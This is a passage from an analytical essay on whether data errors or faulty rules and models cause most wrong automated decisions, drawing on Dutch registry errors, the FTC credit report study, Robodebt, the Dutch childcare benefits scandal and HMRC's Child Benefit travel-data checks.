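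In *The Digital Cage*, a talk about the book he and Peeters wrote, Widlak illustrates the problem with Esther, a model citizen whose work often takes her abroad. She loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. This happens because a municipality changes one entry, the registry passes the change on, and each agency applies its own rule to it. Widlak calls this the snowball effect, because organisations that have never dealt with the person start to act on the change.

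Esther's case may not be a data error. If registry law treats someone who travels that much as a non-resident, her entry is correct by the registry's definition, and the fault lies in other agencies' rules. The same goes for a homeless person whose file correctly lists no home address. But when a municipality wrongly records that a resident has left the country, every agency that relies on the entry starts with the same error.

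A shared register concentrates errors on fewer people. If ten agencies kept separate address lists, each with 2.6% of entries wrong at random, about 23% of people would have a wrong address somewhere, though almost nobody would have one everywhere. If the agencies shared one register with the same error rate, only 2.6% of people would have a wrong address, but it would be wrong at all ten agencies. Comparing two agencies' files wouldn't reveal the error, because both would contain the same wrong address.

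### Why a correction may not reach the copies

When the municipality corrects an address, each agency that stored a copy still has to update it. If each of ten agencies does so 95% of the time, all ten copies are corrected in only 60% of cases.

Updating the copies of a record does not reverse the decisions based on them. A corrected address doesn't restart a benefit that an agency stopped three months earlier. Widlak calls the resulting work a correction cascade, in which the person has to approach every organisation that attached an automatic decision to the false entry. She may not know which organisations those are, and according to Widlak, neither the municipality nor the agencies know who uses the data. In a submission to the Dutch Senate, the Kafkabrigade (2021) explained that data sharing had grown through separate deals between agencies, without an overall plan.

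An agency that notices a wrong address can report it to the municipality. But the municipality judges the report under registry law rather than the law that governs the agency's work. If the municipality leaves the entry unchanged, the agency must keep using it.

Errors in Dutch criminal records show how long such problems can last. Between 2014 and May 2025, officials found 867 final judgments in which the name differed from the identity they now considered correct. State Secretary Van Bruggen gave a provisional breakdown in a written answer printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). Spelling mistakes and name changes made up 20% of the cases. Another 10%, or about 87 cases, showed signs that the error had harmed a different person. Officials had detained two people after identity checks and released them when it emerged that they were not the offenders.

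Some of these errors began with suspects giving false names rather than in a database. But changes in the civil registry can pass automatically into the justice system's identity database, and officials could not reverse these automatic changes until early 2026. In 2018, Widlak had proposed that no decision should be made automatically unless it could also be corrected automatically. Some corrections cannot be automatic, however, because only a court may alter a final judgment.

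### What has changed since the Dutch study

Since January 2022, Dutch municipalities have had to register a postal address for lawful residents who have no home and cannot arrange an address themselves, using the municipality's own address if necessary. Before then, municipalities could do this but often refused, and people lost benefits or health insurance as a result.

The interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) assessed the reform in *Evaluatie ambtshalve toekenning van een briefadres* (2025). The number of people with a postal address rose 19.5%, from 57,106 on 1 January 2021 to 68,224 on 1 January 2022. The new duty began on the second date, so almost all of the increase appears to have come before it. The number has changed little since. Registrations that municipalities made on their own initiative rose to 7,864 in 2022, then fell to about 6,400 in 2024, fewer than before the reform.

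The ministry concluded that it could not attribute the increase to the law, because nobody records why people need a postal address or how many requests municipalities refuse. Only 105 of 342 municipalities replied to its survey, and more than 80% of those reported an increase in applications.

People can take unresolved errors to a national reporting point, which opened in 2021. It received 504 reports in its first year and 1,115 in 2023, according to Panteia's *Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties*. Reports may have increased only because more people have heard of it.

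The government also looks for wrong addresses itself, a task the registry law has included since 15 May 2023. One profile selects homes where people used to live but where nobody has been registered for at least a year, in case somebody is living there unrecorded. The software only sends a warning. According to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, a person decides whether to investigate, does the investigating, sometimes with a home visit, and decides whether to change the entry. A home visit can correct errors that comparing databases would never find.

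RvIG (2026), the agency that manages the registry's central systems, has introduced software that compares entries with outside sources. Checking custody details against the courts' register can expose a false entry, because the courts made the custody decisions, but checking an address against the register of buildings shows only that the building exists.

Known errors remain despite these measures. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that many migrant workers from other EU countries live in the Netherlands but are registered as non-residents with a foreign address. The registry's average accuracy could improve even if these records stayed wrong.

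### The case for high-volume processing

Manual processing would produce errors too. By Widlak's 2018 count, UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, made nearly 17 million decisions a year on whether to continue a benefit. Making these by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 1,800 full-time staff. If they made a mistake in one case in 200, about 85,000 decisions a year would be wrong.

Some of the data that software uses are very good. Dutch income records are more than 99.98% complete and correct, according to NL Digital Government. The tax authority was receiving nearly 9 million applications a year for income-related allowances. If each depended on one income figure, fewer than 1,800 a year would have involved a wrong one. A shared register also spares people from giving the same fact to every agency, which ATR sees as its main benefit.

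Software applies one rule to everybody, whereas two clerks may judge the same case differently. When the rule is faulty, the software repeats the fault, as at the VA. The agency can rerun the cases if it kept the inputs, as with the Equifax scores. Applying the same rule to everybody doesn't help a person whose input is false, because she receives the result that would be right for somebody else.

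High-volume checks also find real overpayments. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions says its targeted reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect Universal Credit payments. That figure is the department's own and leaves out the burden on claimants whose reviews found nothing wrong. A programme in which four reviews out of five find no error can still save a lot of money, so the savings alone don't measure how accurate the flags are.

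*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) proposes using automation to catch clerical mistakes in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. After a caseworker reached a preliminary decision, a language model would read the documents in the file and flag possible errors for staff to review. Comparing the recorded income with a payslip can expose a typing mistake that checking the income field alone would miss, but it can't help if the payslip is out of date.

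The study is a simulation that assumes 80% of the flags are right, which is much more plausible for common clerical mistakes than for rare kinds of ineligibility. If 10% of cases contain an error and the model catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag up to 2.5% of the correct cases and still meet that assumption. If only 0.1% of cases contain an error, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

Digital Government Hub's *Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens* describes a study of American unemployment insurance in which automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. According to Leiden University, the researchers' explanation is that many connected parts behave in ways that are hard to predict. A registry's effects are also hard to predict when nobody can list its users.

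An agency can keep much of the speed while limiting what the software may do alone. The Dutch municipality of Emmen uses an algorithm to check declarations such as changes of address. According to the municipality, the software can approve a declaration, but it queues anything irregular, and only a civil servant can reject it. A data error may therefore delay an honest resident's declaration but cannot cause an automatic rejection. A false declaration that looks ordinary can still get through, which puts the wrong address in the registry that every other agency uses.

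## Are data errors the main cause of wrong decisions?

The claim that data errors cause most wrong automated decisions rests on a short argument:

1. An organisation writes its decision rule once and tests it before use.
2. The inputs are millions of separate facts about people, and nobody tests them one by one.
3. So most individual wrong results come from the inputs.

The argument fits Joan Pereira's bank fairly well. The bank applies a single points rule, which a careful programmer could check in an afternoon, to entries from thousands of shops, phone companies and courts. But a tested rule can still be wrong, and the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true.

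### Many false facts and one faulty rule

Testers compare software with its specification, so they will not find a fault in the specification itself. They also tend to test only the cases they have thought of. The programmer who forgot the bank's exemption for debts below €50 would probably have forgotten to test it too. Most organisations also have to revise their rules. Benefit rates and tax thresholds change every year, and each new version can introduce another mistake.

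The premise about inputs is closer to the truth, although untested facts are not necessarily doubtful. Almost all Dutch income records, for instance, are correct. Many false facts also do not change the result.

The weak point is the step to the conclusion. There are far more facts than rules, but a false fact usually affects one person, while a faulty rule can affect everyone. Suppose a decision uses k facts, each fact is false with probability e, and a false fact changes the result with probability s. If errors are independent, the share of decisions that data errors get wrong is

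1 − (1 − es)ᵏ ≈ kes

With ten facts, of which 1% are false, and one false fact in ten changing the result, about 1% of decisions are wrong.

Suppose 100 programmes each make a million decisions at this error rate, and five of them also have a rule error that gives the wrong result in 20% of cases. Data errors cause about 10,000 wrong decisions in each programme, or a million in total. The five faulty rules cause 200,000 each, which is also a million in total. Data errors are therefore the only cause of wrong decisions in 95 of the 100 programmes, but they account for half of all wrong decisions. If the faulty rules gave the wrong result in 50% of cases, the share caused by data errors would fall to 29%.

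These invented numbers show how two experienced people can disagree. An auditor who examines a randomly chosen programme will very probably find only data errors, while a lawyer who represents the victims of failed programmes will mostly meet people harmed by a bad rule.

### Errors in American credit reports

The best evidence for the claim comes from a credit report study that Congress ordered in 2003 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed in 2012. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), the three large credit bureaus supplied a random list of 174,680 people, from which the FTC invited participants. Pilot studies had found that people with low credit scores were less likely to volunteer and more likely to have errors in their reports, so the FTC sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. The 1,001 participants matched the population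 of people with credit files in credit score, age, gender and region.

Each participant went through all three of their credit reports by phone with a researcher. If they found a mistake in information that affects the FICO score, which most American lenders use, the researcher drafted a dispute letter. The participant signed it and mailed it to the bureau, which could not tell that the letter came from a study. At least eight weeks later, the researchers obtained the disputed reports again, and FICO supplied new scores. The study thus applied the correct-the-record test to credit scores rather than loan decisions.

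| Result | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Lenders use risk tiers to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, so the last row is the most relevant to decisions. Five percent of the roughly 200 million Americans with credit files is about 10 million people. For more than half of the 129 people, scores changed by less than 20 points. The FTC said in its press release that about one participant in 20 had a change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100.

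The count of confirmed errors may be too low. The bureaus refused all the changes that 56 participants requested and some of those that another 109 requested. A year later, researchers interviewed 121 people with unresolved disputes and found that 37 accepted that the bureau was right and 84 still believed that at least one entry was false. Half of the 84 planned to drop their disputes, most often because they had lost interest or thought the error was unimportant.

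The study was also better at finding errors that harmed people than errors that helped them. Someone whose file omits a default has little reason to mention it, and only nine participants ended up with a lower score. Lenders would care about those omissions, which lead them to make loans they should have refused.

Participants said the account was not theirs in over 80% of disputes about debts in collection and about 35% of disputes about ordinary accounts such as credit cards. Some of these entries were probably false matches, although identity theft produces the same complaint.

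The credit industry's main objection is that most errors don't matter to lenders. FICO's *Credit Reports Are More Reliable Than They Get Credit For* cites a 2011 study by PERC, a consulting group, in which fewer than 1% of reports led to a dispute that raised a credit score by 25 points or more. The credit bureaus sponsored the study. The FTC explains that PERC's rate is lower partly because PERC counted reports rather than people, and most people have three reports.

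The different unit doesn't explain the whole gap. If about 50 people in the FTC study had a change of more than 25 points, and each had it on only one report, that is still 1.7% of the 2,968 reports. But the FTC's results support the main point of the objection. Of the 206 people whose reports changed, 154 did not move to a better tier. The popular statistic that one in five Americans has an error on a credit report is therefore a poor measure of how many get the wrong loan.

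### Wrong predictions from correct files

The FTC measured how often correcting a file changes the score, but not how often a correct file produces a wrong prediction. Without that number, nobody can say whether data errors cause more wrong decisions than wrong predictions from correct files.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, and a bank uses a model with an AUC of 0.8 to refuse the 200 who look riskiest. If the scores of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves of equal width, the bank refuses about 30 people who would default and 170 who would have repaid. If it refuses only the riskiest 100, about 79 of them would have repaid. Even without data errors, the bank in either case turns away more reliable borrowers than the 52 in 1,001 people whom the FTC found in the wrong tier.

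Whether those 170 refusals were wrong depends on what counts as a wrong decision. The bank estimated an average default risk of 15% for the people it refused, and 15% of them would have defaulted, so the estimate was accurate for the group. If a decision is wrong whenever the prediction turns out false, model errors probably outnumber data errors in lending. If it is wrong only when the bank would have decided differently on the true facts, none of those 170 refusals was wrong, and data errors are the main cause almost by definition. People who disagree about the main cause of wrong decisions are often using different definitions of "wrong".

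Poor predictions can also come from data that contain no errors. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) investigated why credit scores predict default less accurately for some Americans than for others. They linked TransUnion's credit records on 50 million people with property records and marketing data. The AUC of a widely used score was 7–9% lower for minority and low-income mortgage applicants than for other applicants.

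One possible reason for the gap was that developers had built the scoring model mainly around the larger group. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on data from 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 facts about each. They trained a separate model for each group, and in another version gave the smaller group as much weight as the larger one. Neither change had much effect on the gap.

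They then compared the files themselves. Scores predicted default poorly for people with short credit histories, past defaults or only one type of loan. The AUC was 0.72 for files with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for files with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. The researchers divided applicants into nine types of file and calculated that the mix of types explained 46–53% of the gap in AUC. Between minority and other applicants, for example, it explained 0.025 of the total gap of 0.054.

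This is good evidence that better algorithms alone will not fix the problem, but it is weak evidence about data errors, because the "noise" in the paper's title mostly means a lack of information. A 22-year-old woman who has had one credit card has a thin credit file, but every entry in it may be true. If so, and the bank refuses her although she would have repaid, the file contains no error to correct. The refusal is a model error, even though no model could do much better with the same file.

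Some thin files omit real loans because the lender never reports to the large bureaus. Blattner and Nelson checked one source of such omissions by adding payday loans from a specialist bureau, and the gap did not shrink. The unexplained half of the gap was concentrated among people with no recorded default. The researchers suggest that lenders may fail to report some people's first default, which would be a data error, or that first defaults may be harder to predict in some groups because their incomes are less stable. They could not separate these explanations, so they give no figure for false records. Their 46–53% is also a share of the difference between groups, not of all wrong decisions.

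The problem is still considerable. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for every group reduced the gap in approval rates by up to half.

### What official figures say about causes

The US Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Improper Payments* estimates that agencies made about $186 billion in improper payments in the 2025 fiscal year, $24 billion more than the year before. Overpayments made up 82% of the total and underpayments 5%. For another 8%, the agency could not tell whether the payment was right. The remaining 5% were "technically improper", meaning the right person received the right amount but the agency broke a procedural rule.

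These categories describe the kind of mistake, not its cause. The government's 2024 dataset had a separate table of root causes, but the 2025 dataset left it out, according to *Improper Payments Down from Covid-Era Highs* by Open the Books, a group that campaigns against wasteful public spending. The group asked three government bodies why the table was missing and said that none had replied. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) also reported that the causes were missing, but it relied on Open the Books.

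The older tables would not have settled the question anyway, because they classify payments by whether the agency had the information it needed to check them. The government's page on *Federal Employees Health Benefits*, which covers one group of insurers for federal staff, lists $26.91 million in overpayments. Somebody failed to consult available information for $26.77 million of this, and the information was out of reach for the other $0.14 million. The page's examples of faults in systems and record-keeping include contract terms that staff entered late, which would be stale records, and wrong calculations of which insurer should pay, which could be rule errors. Both might appear under "failure to access data".

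The clearest recent breakdown by cause covers only health programmes. It comes from CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026).

| Programme | Improper payments | Causes that CMS names |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | $37.39 billion | Insufficient documentation (77%) |
| Children's Health Insurance Program | $1.37 billion | Insufficient documentation (56%) |
| Medicare Advantage | $23.67 billion | Mostly diagnoses that the insurer's documents did not support |
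| Premium tax credits on the federal marketplace | $0.66 billion | Manual errors (47%); right payment but wrong procedure (about 43%) |

The largest cause, insufficient documentation, usually means that the reviewer couldn't tell whether a payment was correct. If a payslip is missing, the reported income may be false or accurate. About $28.9 billion of Medicaid's improper payments therefore cannot be classified as either data errors or rule errors.

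Only the premium tax credits, which reduce the price of private insurance, have a cause that looks like a data error. Staff accepted documents on which the name or birth date differed too much from the applicant's, or entered information incorrectly into the tool that verifies income. These manual errors came to about $310 million, less than 0.2% of the government's total. The true share of data errors must be much higher, since many unsupported diagnoses are presumably false, but no one can calculate it from the published figures.

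Official estimates also miss errors in the requirements themselves. CMS defines an improper payment as one that does not meet the programme's requirements, so a payment that follows an unlawful or senseless requirement counts as proper.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme followed such a policy on a large scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the welfare agency Centrelink compared the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the totals seemed inconsistent, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years after they had earned the wages. If they did not supply payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

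Mia Tran, a hypothetical warehouse worker, earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in total. She then lost her job, correctly reported no income for the next 13 fortnights, and received a benefit of A$550 each fortnight. Under a simplified version of the Australian rules, a claimant can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, then loses 50 cents of it for every further dollar.

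| Each fortnight on benefits | True income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Correct benefit according to the calculation | A$550 | A$100 |
| Supposed debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The tax office's annual figure and Mia's reports were both right, so a reviewer who checked every record in her file would find nothing to correct, and a second run would produce the same debt. Averaging fails for people who move in and out of work, who are the people most likely to claim unemployment benefits, but a test on someone who earned the same amount all year would have given a correct result. Michigan's automated fraud system for unemployment benefits also spread people's earnings over weeks in which they had not earned them.

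Centrelink received true figures and produced the false A$1,000 itself, as its policy required, whereas a county that buys a broker's data receives a price that is already wrong. One could still call the A$1,000 a data error, because it is a false statement about Mia's income and the debt calculation uses it. The false house prices in Cook County also came from a bad formula. Anyone counting errors by cause has to decide how to classify such figures, and the decision affects hundreds of thousands of Australian cases.

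In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2021 federal judge Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. His figure depends on how Centrelink calculated the debts, not on what each person had earned, so some of those people may have owed something. The scheme also had data errors. The system could count the same wages twice if an employer appeared under different names in the tax and welfare records, and better matching would have helped those workers, though not Mia.

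### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare, and the parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. For years, officials applied the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share had to return the whole allowance.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €13,500 a year. The allowance covers €12,000, and she owes the remaining €1,500 but has proof of paying only €1,300. A proportional rule would reduce her allowance by about €178. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full €12,000 because of the €200 shortfall. Her records could all be correct, including the one that showed the shortfall.

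The tax authority also used a statistical model to choose applications for closer checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. Correct citizenship data would not have solved this problem, because the objection was to using nationality at all.

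The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted the all-or-nothing approach for years before it changed its position in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the treatment of the parents in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

This case is less clear-cut than Robodebt because officials made many of the decisions after the model had selected an application, and false records made the consequences worse. The tax authority kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, often without good reason. It also labelled parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which could prevent them from repaying in affordable instalments. Correcting a false label might have allowed a parent to repay in instalments, but the authority would still have demanded the entire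 allowance back.

### The 2023 Medicaid fault

When American states restarted Medicaid renewals in 2023, the software was supposed to check each person separately. Separate checks matter because children qualify at higher family incomes than their parents. In about 30 states, however, the software checked the household as a unit and renewed nobody if it could not renew every member automatically.

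Suppose a mother of two earns $3,300 a month, and her state's monthly income limit is $2,860 for adults and $4,140 for children. The state has her correct income on file, so its software should renew the children immediately and ask for more information only about the mother. Instead, it sends a form that covers the whole family. If the form doesn't come back, the children lose their insurance even though the state's records show that they qualify.

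CMS told the states in August 2023 to look for this fault. In September it announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain coverage they had lost despite correct income records.

A correct address might have protected some of the children. If the form went to a family's old flat, the faulty software and the stale address both caused the loss of coverage, because the children would probably have stayed insured if either had been right. Someone filling in a table that allows one cause per case will probably choose the stale address, because the returned envelope is in the file.

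### What a file reviewer notices

Most counts of errors come from reviews of individual cases, which make some causes much easier to find than others. A reviewer who sees one address in the database and another on last week's letter has good reason to suspect a data error. If a model gives too much weight to the applicant's age, no document in the file will contradict it. The reviewer would need the results of many similar cases to notice the pattern, and for refused applicants those results often don't exist. Blattner and Nelson, for example, had to estimate the default risk of people without a mortgage from how they repaid other debts, such as car loans.

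Rule errors are somewhere in between. A reviewer can catch one if she knows the law well enough to see that the software misapplied it, but reviewers usually check cases against the organisation's own instructions. An Australian official who followed the policy on averaging, for example, would have confirmed Mia's debt.

Counts of errors by type can be far off when reviewers recognise some types more often than others. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions, and reviewers recognise 60% of the data errors, 15% of the rule errors and 2% of the model errors.

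| Cause | Wrong decisions | Found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | 300 | 180 |
| Rule error | 400 | 60 |
| Model error | 300 | 6 |

Reviewers would attribute 73% of the mistakes they found to data errors, although data errors caused 30% of all mistakes. The detection rates in this example are invented. An agency could correct its own count by dividing the number of mistakes found from each cause by the detection rate for that cause, but to measure those rates it would need a set of cases whose true causes it already knew.

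Other sources have the opposite bias. Courts and parliaments investigate faults that harm thousands of people in the same way, so a list of famous scandals will consist mostly of rule errors. A mistake in one person's record, such as a wrong birth date, doesn't lead to a public inquiry. Many people with data errors also never complain, or give up when their first dispute fails. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal show that rule errors can do enormous damage, but not how common those errors are.

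### Where the claim fits

The claim that data errors are the main cause of wrong decisions fits best where the right answer depends on one or two simple facts, such as whether a voter is a citizen or whether an applicant has a conviction. The rules in these cases leave little room for error, and the false flags in Texas and the corrected reports at First Advantage came overwhelmingly from stale records and false matches. Even in Texas, though, some wrongly flagged voters had their registrations cancelled because a rule treated a failure to reply as proof that they were not citizens.

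In credit, whether data errors are the main cause of wrong decisions depends on what counts as wrong. Data errors put about one American in 20 in a worse risk tier, and correcting the file fixes the problem. But if every refusal of a reliable borrower counts as wrong, most wrong decisions probably come from the limits of prediction. The case for data errors as the main cause is weaker still in child protection, where even a model with perfect inputs often ranks families in the wrong order.

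Benefits are the hardest sector to judge because their rules are long and their inputs change from month to month. In a programme with a sound rule, stale incomes and addresses may well cause most of the mistakes. But one bad rule can produce more wrong decisions than years of ordinary data errors, as the invented example of 100 programmes suggests. For medical claims, insurers' reasons for denial are too vague to support a conclusion either way.

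No government or research group appears to have published a count of wrong automated decisions by cause, even for a single sector. Researchers would need to take a random sample of both approvals and refusals, check each fact against an independent source, correct the false ones and run the decisions again. They would then have to compare the rule with the law and, where a decision relied on a prediction, wait to see whether it came true. The FTC did the part that concerns records for one kind of score, which took two pilot studies and nine years.

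## What does a person reading the file catch?

In a file review, a person examines one case, with its documents and history, before or after the decision. A loan officer who read Joan Pereira's file before the bank refused her could have found any of the false entries. Each required a different check, because a paid debt still listed as owed, a namesake's default and a wrong employment code leave different traces.

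### Four checks

To find out whether Joan still owes €600 on her store card, the officer needs an independent source, such as her March bank statement, which shows the payment.

The officer may recognize from the dates alone that the default belongs to Joan's namesake. If the other woman opened her account in 1999, Joan, who was born in 1985, would have been 14. False matches can produce impossible sequences like this because they combine two people's records.

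The officer can catch the wrong employment code just by reading Joan's form. She wrote that she had a permanent contract, but the clerk entered "casual". Free text is good evidence of miscoding because the coder usually worked from it.

The loan that Joan repaid under her maiden name is harder to find, because nothing in the file looks wrong. The officer will probably learn about it only by asking Joan whether she has ever borrowed under another name.

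| What the reviewer does | Error it exposes best | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the entry with an independent source | Stale record | The other source is out of date too |
| Looks for events that can't all have happened | False match | The two people have similar histories |
| Reads notes, letters and forms | Miscoding | The system kept only the code |
| Asks the person | Missed match or missing record | The letter goes astray, or she can't prove her answer |

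Software can do some of this work. For example, it can easily compare two dates once somebody has thought of the comparison. But a person can choose which source to consult after seeing the case, as SAVE's staff do when its automatic search can't confirm that somebody is a citizen.

### Child Benefit and the passenger lists

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, introduced a check against an independent source, dropped it and brought it back within two years. The figures come from the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation for Parliament.

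HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants normally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's sixteenth birthday. If the family emigrates without reporting it, the record of where they live goes stale and the payments continue.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office, the interior ministry, the names, birth dates, addresses and national insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared these details with airline data and sent back 4,262 matches, meaning people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 matches for simple reasons, such as the claimant's death.

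Experienced staff then looked up the remaining 4,183 people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They removed 527 people, or 12% of the original matches, who seemed to have kept working in the UK. This took judgement because, for example, company pensions also go through PAYE, and a pensioner can draw one while living in Spain.

HMRC opened an enquiry into each of the other 3,656 cases, immediately stopping the payments and asking the claimant for proof of residence. It found that 2,245 of these claimants, or 61%, were ineligible. HMRC considered the pilot a success because its other Child Benefit enquiries found 50% of claimants ineligible.

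The remaining 1,411 claimants were eligible, but HMRC cleared them only after it had stopped their payments and asked them for evidence. If everyone the payroll check removed was also eligible, the travel data had wrongly flagged 1,938 people, and the check caught 27% of these errors. A payroll check can't clear parents who are self-employed or don't have a job.

### The 2025 rollout

HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff for the full programme. When they weren't available in time, it hired temporary staff, but considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, officials decided to move the check to the end of the process, so HMRC would suspend payments before doing it. Nobody formally assessed the risk of this change.

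The programme began in August. In the programme's busiest week, in October, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in the whole pilot. By the end of that month it had suspended 23,794 claims. People who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received a form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff decided to suspend payments. Staff were therefore involved in both versions of the process, but only those in the pilot looked at payroll evidence before suspending payments.

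In mid-October HMRC noticed that calls from claimants were rising, and newspapers and members of parliament began to report that eligible families had lost their payments. HMRC stopped opening enquiries, apologised and let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK. It also trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check, which led it to reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November.

By April 2026 HMRC had classed 59% of the 23,794 claims as eligible and 38% as ineligible, and 3% were still open. The payroll check had cleared 5,327 of the eligible claims, and HMRC had confirmed the other 8,829. The figure of over 8,000 in the National Audit Office's summary seems to leave out the people whom the payroll check cleared.

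HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. By April, it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. It offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, so the small sum is weak evidence that few families suffered.

### What was wrong with the travel data

Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the data include people who booked a flight but didn't take it. The UK does not collect border data when people leave, and its records of arrivals were not on the system the Home Office used to share data. As a result, a booked flight out with no flight home looked like emigration.

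A family that cancelled a holiday because a child fell ill could appear to have left for good. So could a family that flew to France and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, because the first rollout used only flight data. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from Belfast, return to Dublin and drive across the border. In each case, the system treated a missing record of a return as proof that nobody had returned.

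A payslip from a UK employer or a phone call to the claimant can reveal this kind of error. The auditors also found travel records that belonged to somebody else, and the payroll check might have caught that fault too.

Some claims were for children born after the supposed departure. HMRC checks residence when a parent first claims, so a new claim after the supposed departure suggests the parent had come back or never left. A reviewer could have noticed this just by comparing the child's birth date with the travel dates.

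### Why 61% and 38% are not comparable

The shares of ineligible claimants, 61% with the payroll check and 38% without it, can't be compared to show that dropping the check reduced the share, because they are percentages of different groups. The 61% is a share of enquiries, which in the pilot excluded everyone whom the payroll check had cleared. The 38% is a share of all the matches that HMRC investigated, including people whom the check later cleared.

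| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed as eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed as ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Ineligible, as a share of those the payroll check did not clear | 61% | 49% |

In the rollout, the share of matches who were ineligible claimants fell from 54% to 38%, or from 61% to 49% if we leave out the people whom the payroll check cleared. Moving the check can't directly explain either fall, because each comparison treats those people the same way in both periods. Moving it meant 5,327 people lost their payments before HMRC looked at evidence that would have cleared them.

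Other changes probably affected the share. The pilot covered absences in the previous 12 months, while the rollout covered the previous five years. HMRC had not planned the longer period and noticed it only after the rollout began. It could catch more people who spent several months abroad and have since come home.

People could also confirm their residence by phone, without documents. HMRC thinks this is why a smaller share of claims were ineligible, and the auditors agree that it probably lowered the standard of evidence. The simplified payroll check was also less strict than the pilot's. Some of the people in the 59% may therefore live abroad.

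HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply, so the 38% counted as ineligible probably includes some eligible parents who never received the letter or couldn't cope with the form. The published figures don't separate these parents from claimants who were ineligible.

### Savings and the 2026 redesign

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs, from about 9,500 ineligible claims. That is roughly £6,300 per claim, or four and a half years of payments for one child at the 2026 rate, so the estimate presumably includes years of payments that HMRC would otherwise have made.

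HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims. The saving per claim was almost what it had expected, so the shortfall came from finding fewer ineligible claims. Based on the pilot, HMRC had projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 that the government usually requires. It planned to update these estimates in autumn 2026.

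HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. It now gives claimants a month to reply before it suspends a payment, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and claimants have been able to send evidence online since April.

Several changes correct particular faults in the data. The Home Office now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its search. HMRC removes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the supposed departure. A reviewer might make these last two checks by hand, and software can apply them to everyone once somebody has seen the need.

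HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. In late April it raised the number to 100. At 100 a week, the 23,794 cases of the first rollout would have taken more than four and a half years. HMRC intends to increase the number again, so the early results won't show how well the checks work at higher volumes.

### Michigan's fraud findings

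Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud, in many cases without any staff involvement. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed unemployment claims, flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined some of these cases, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

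The 93% error rate seems to cover only decisions that the software made alone, though people often cite it as the rate for the whole system. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reviewers went through more than 20,000 fully automated cases in 2016. In May 2017 they were still working on roughly 28,000 others in which staff had played some part.

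If 93% of 20,000 automated findings were wrong, 18,600 accusations were false. The error rate for all 48,000 could be anywhere from 39% to 97%, depending on how many of the other 28,000 were also wrong.

The difference between the two groups' error rates would give some idea of how many errors the staff caught, but the groups might not be comparable. If the software passed only difficult cases to staff, for instance, the staff could have made more mistakes than the software and still made fewer than it would have made on the same cases.

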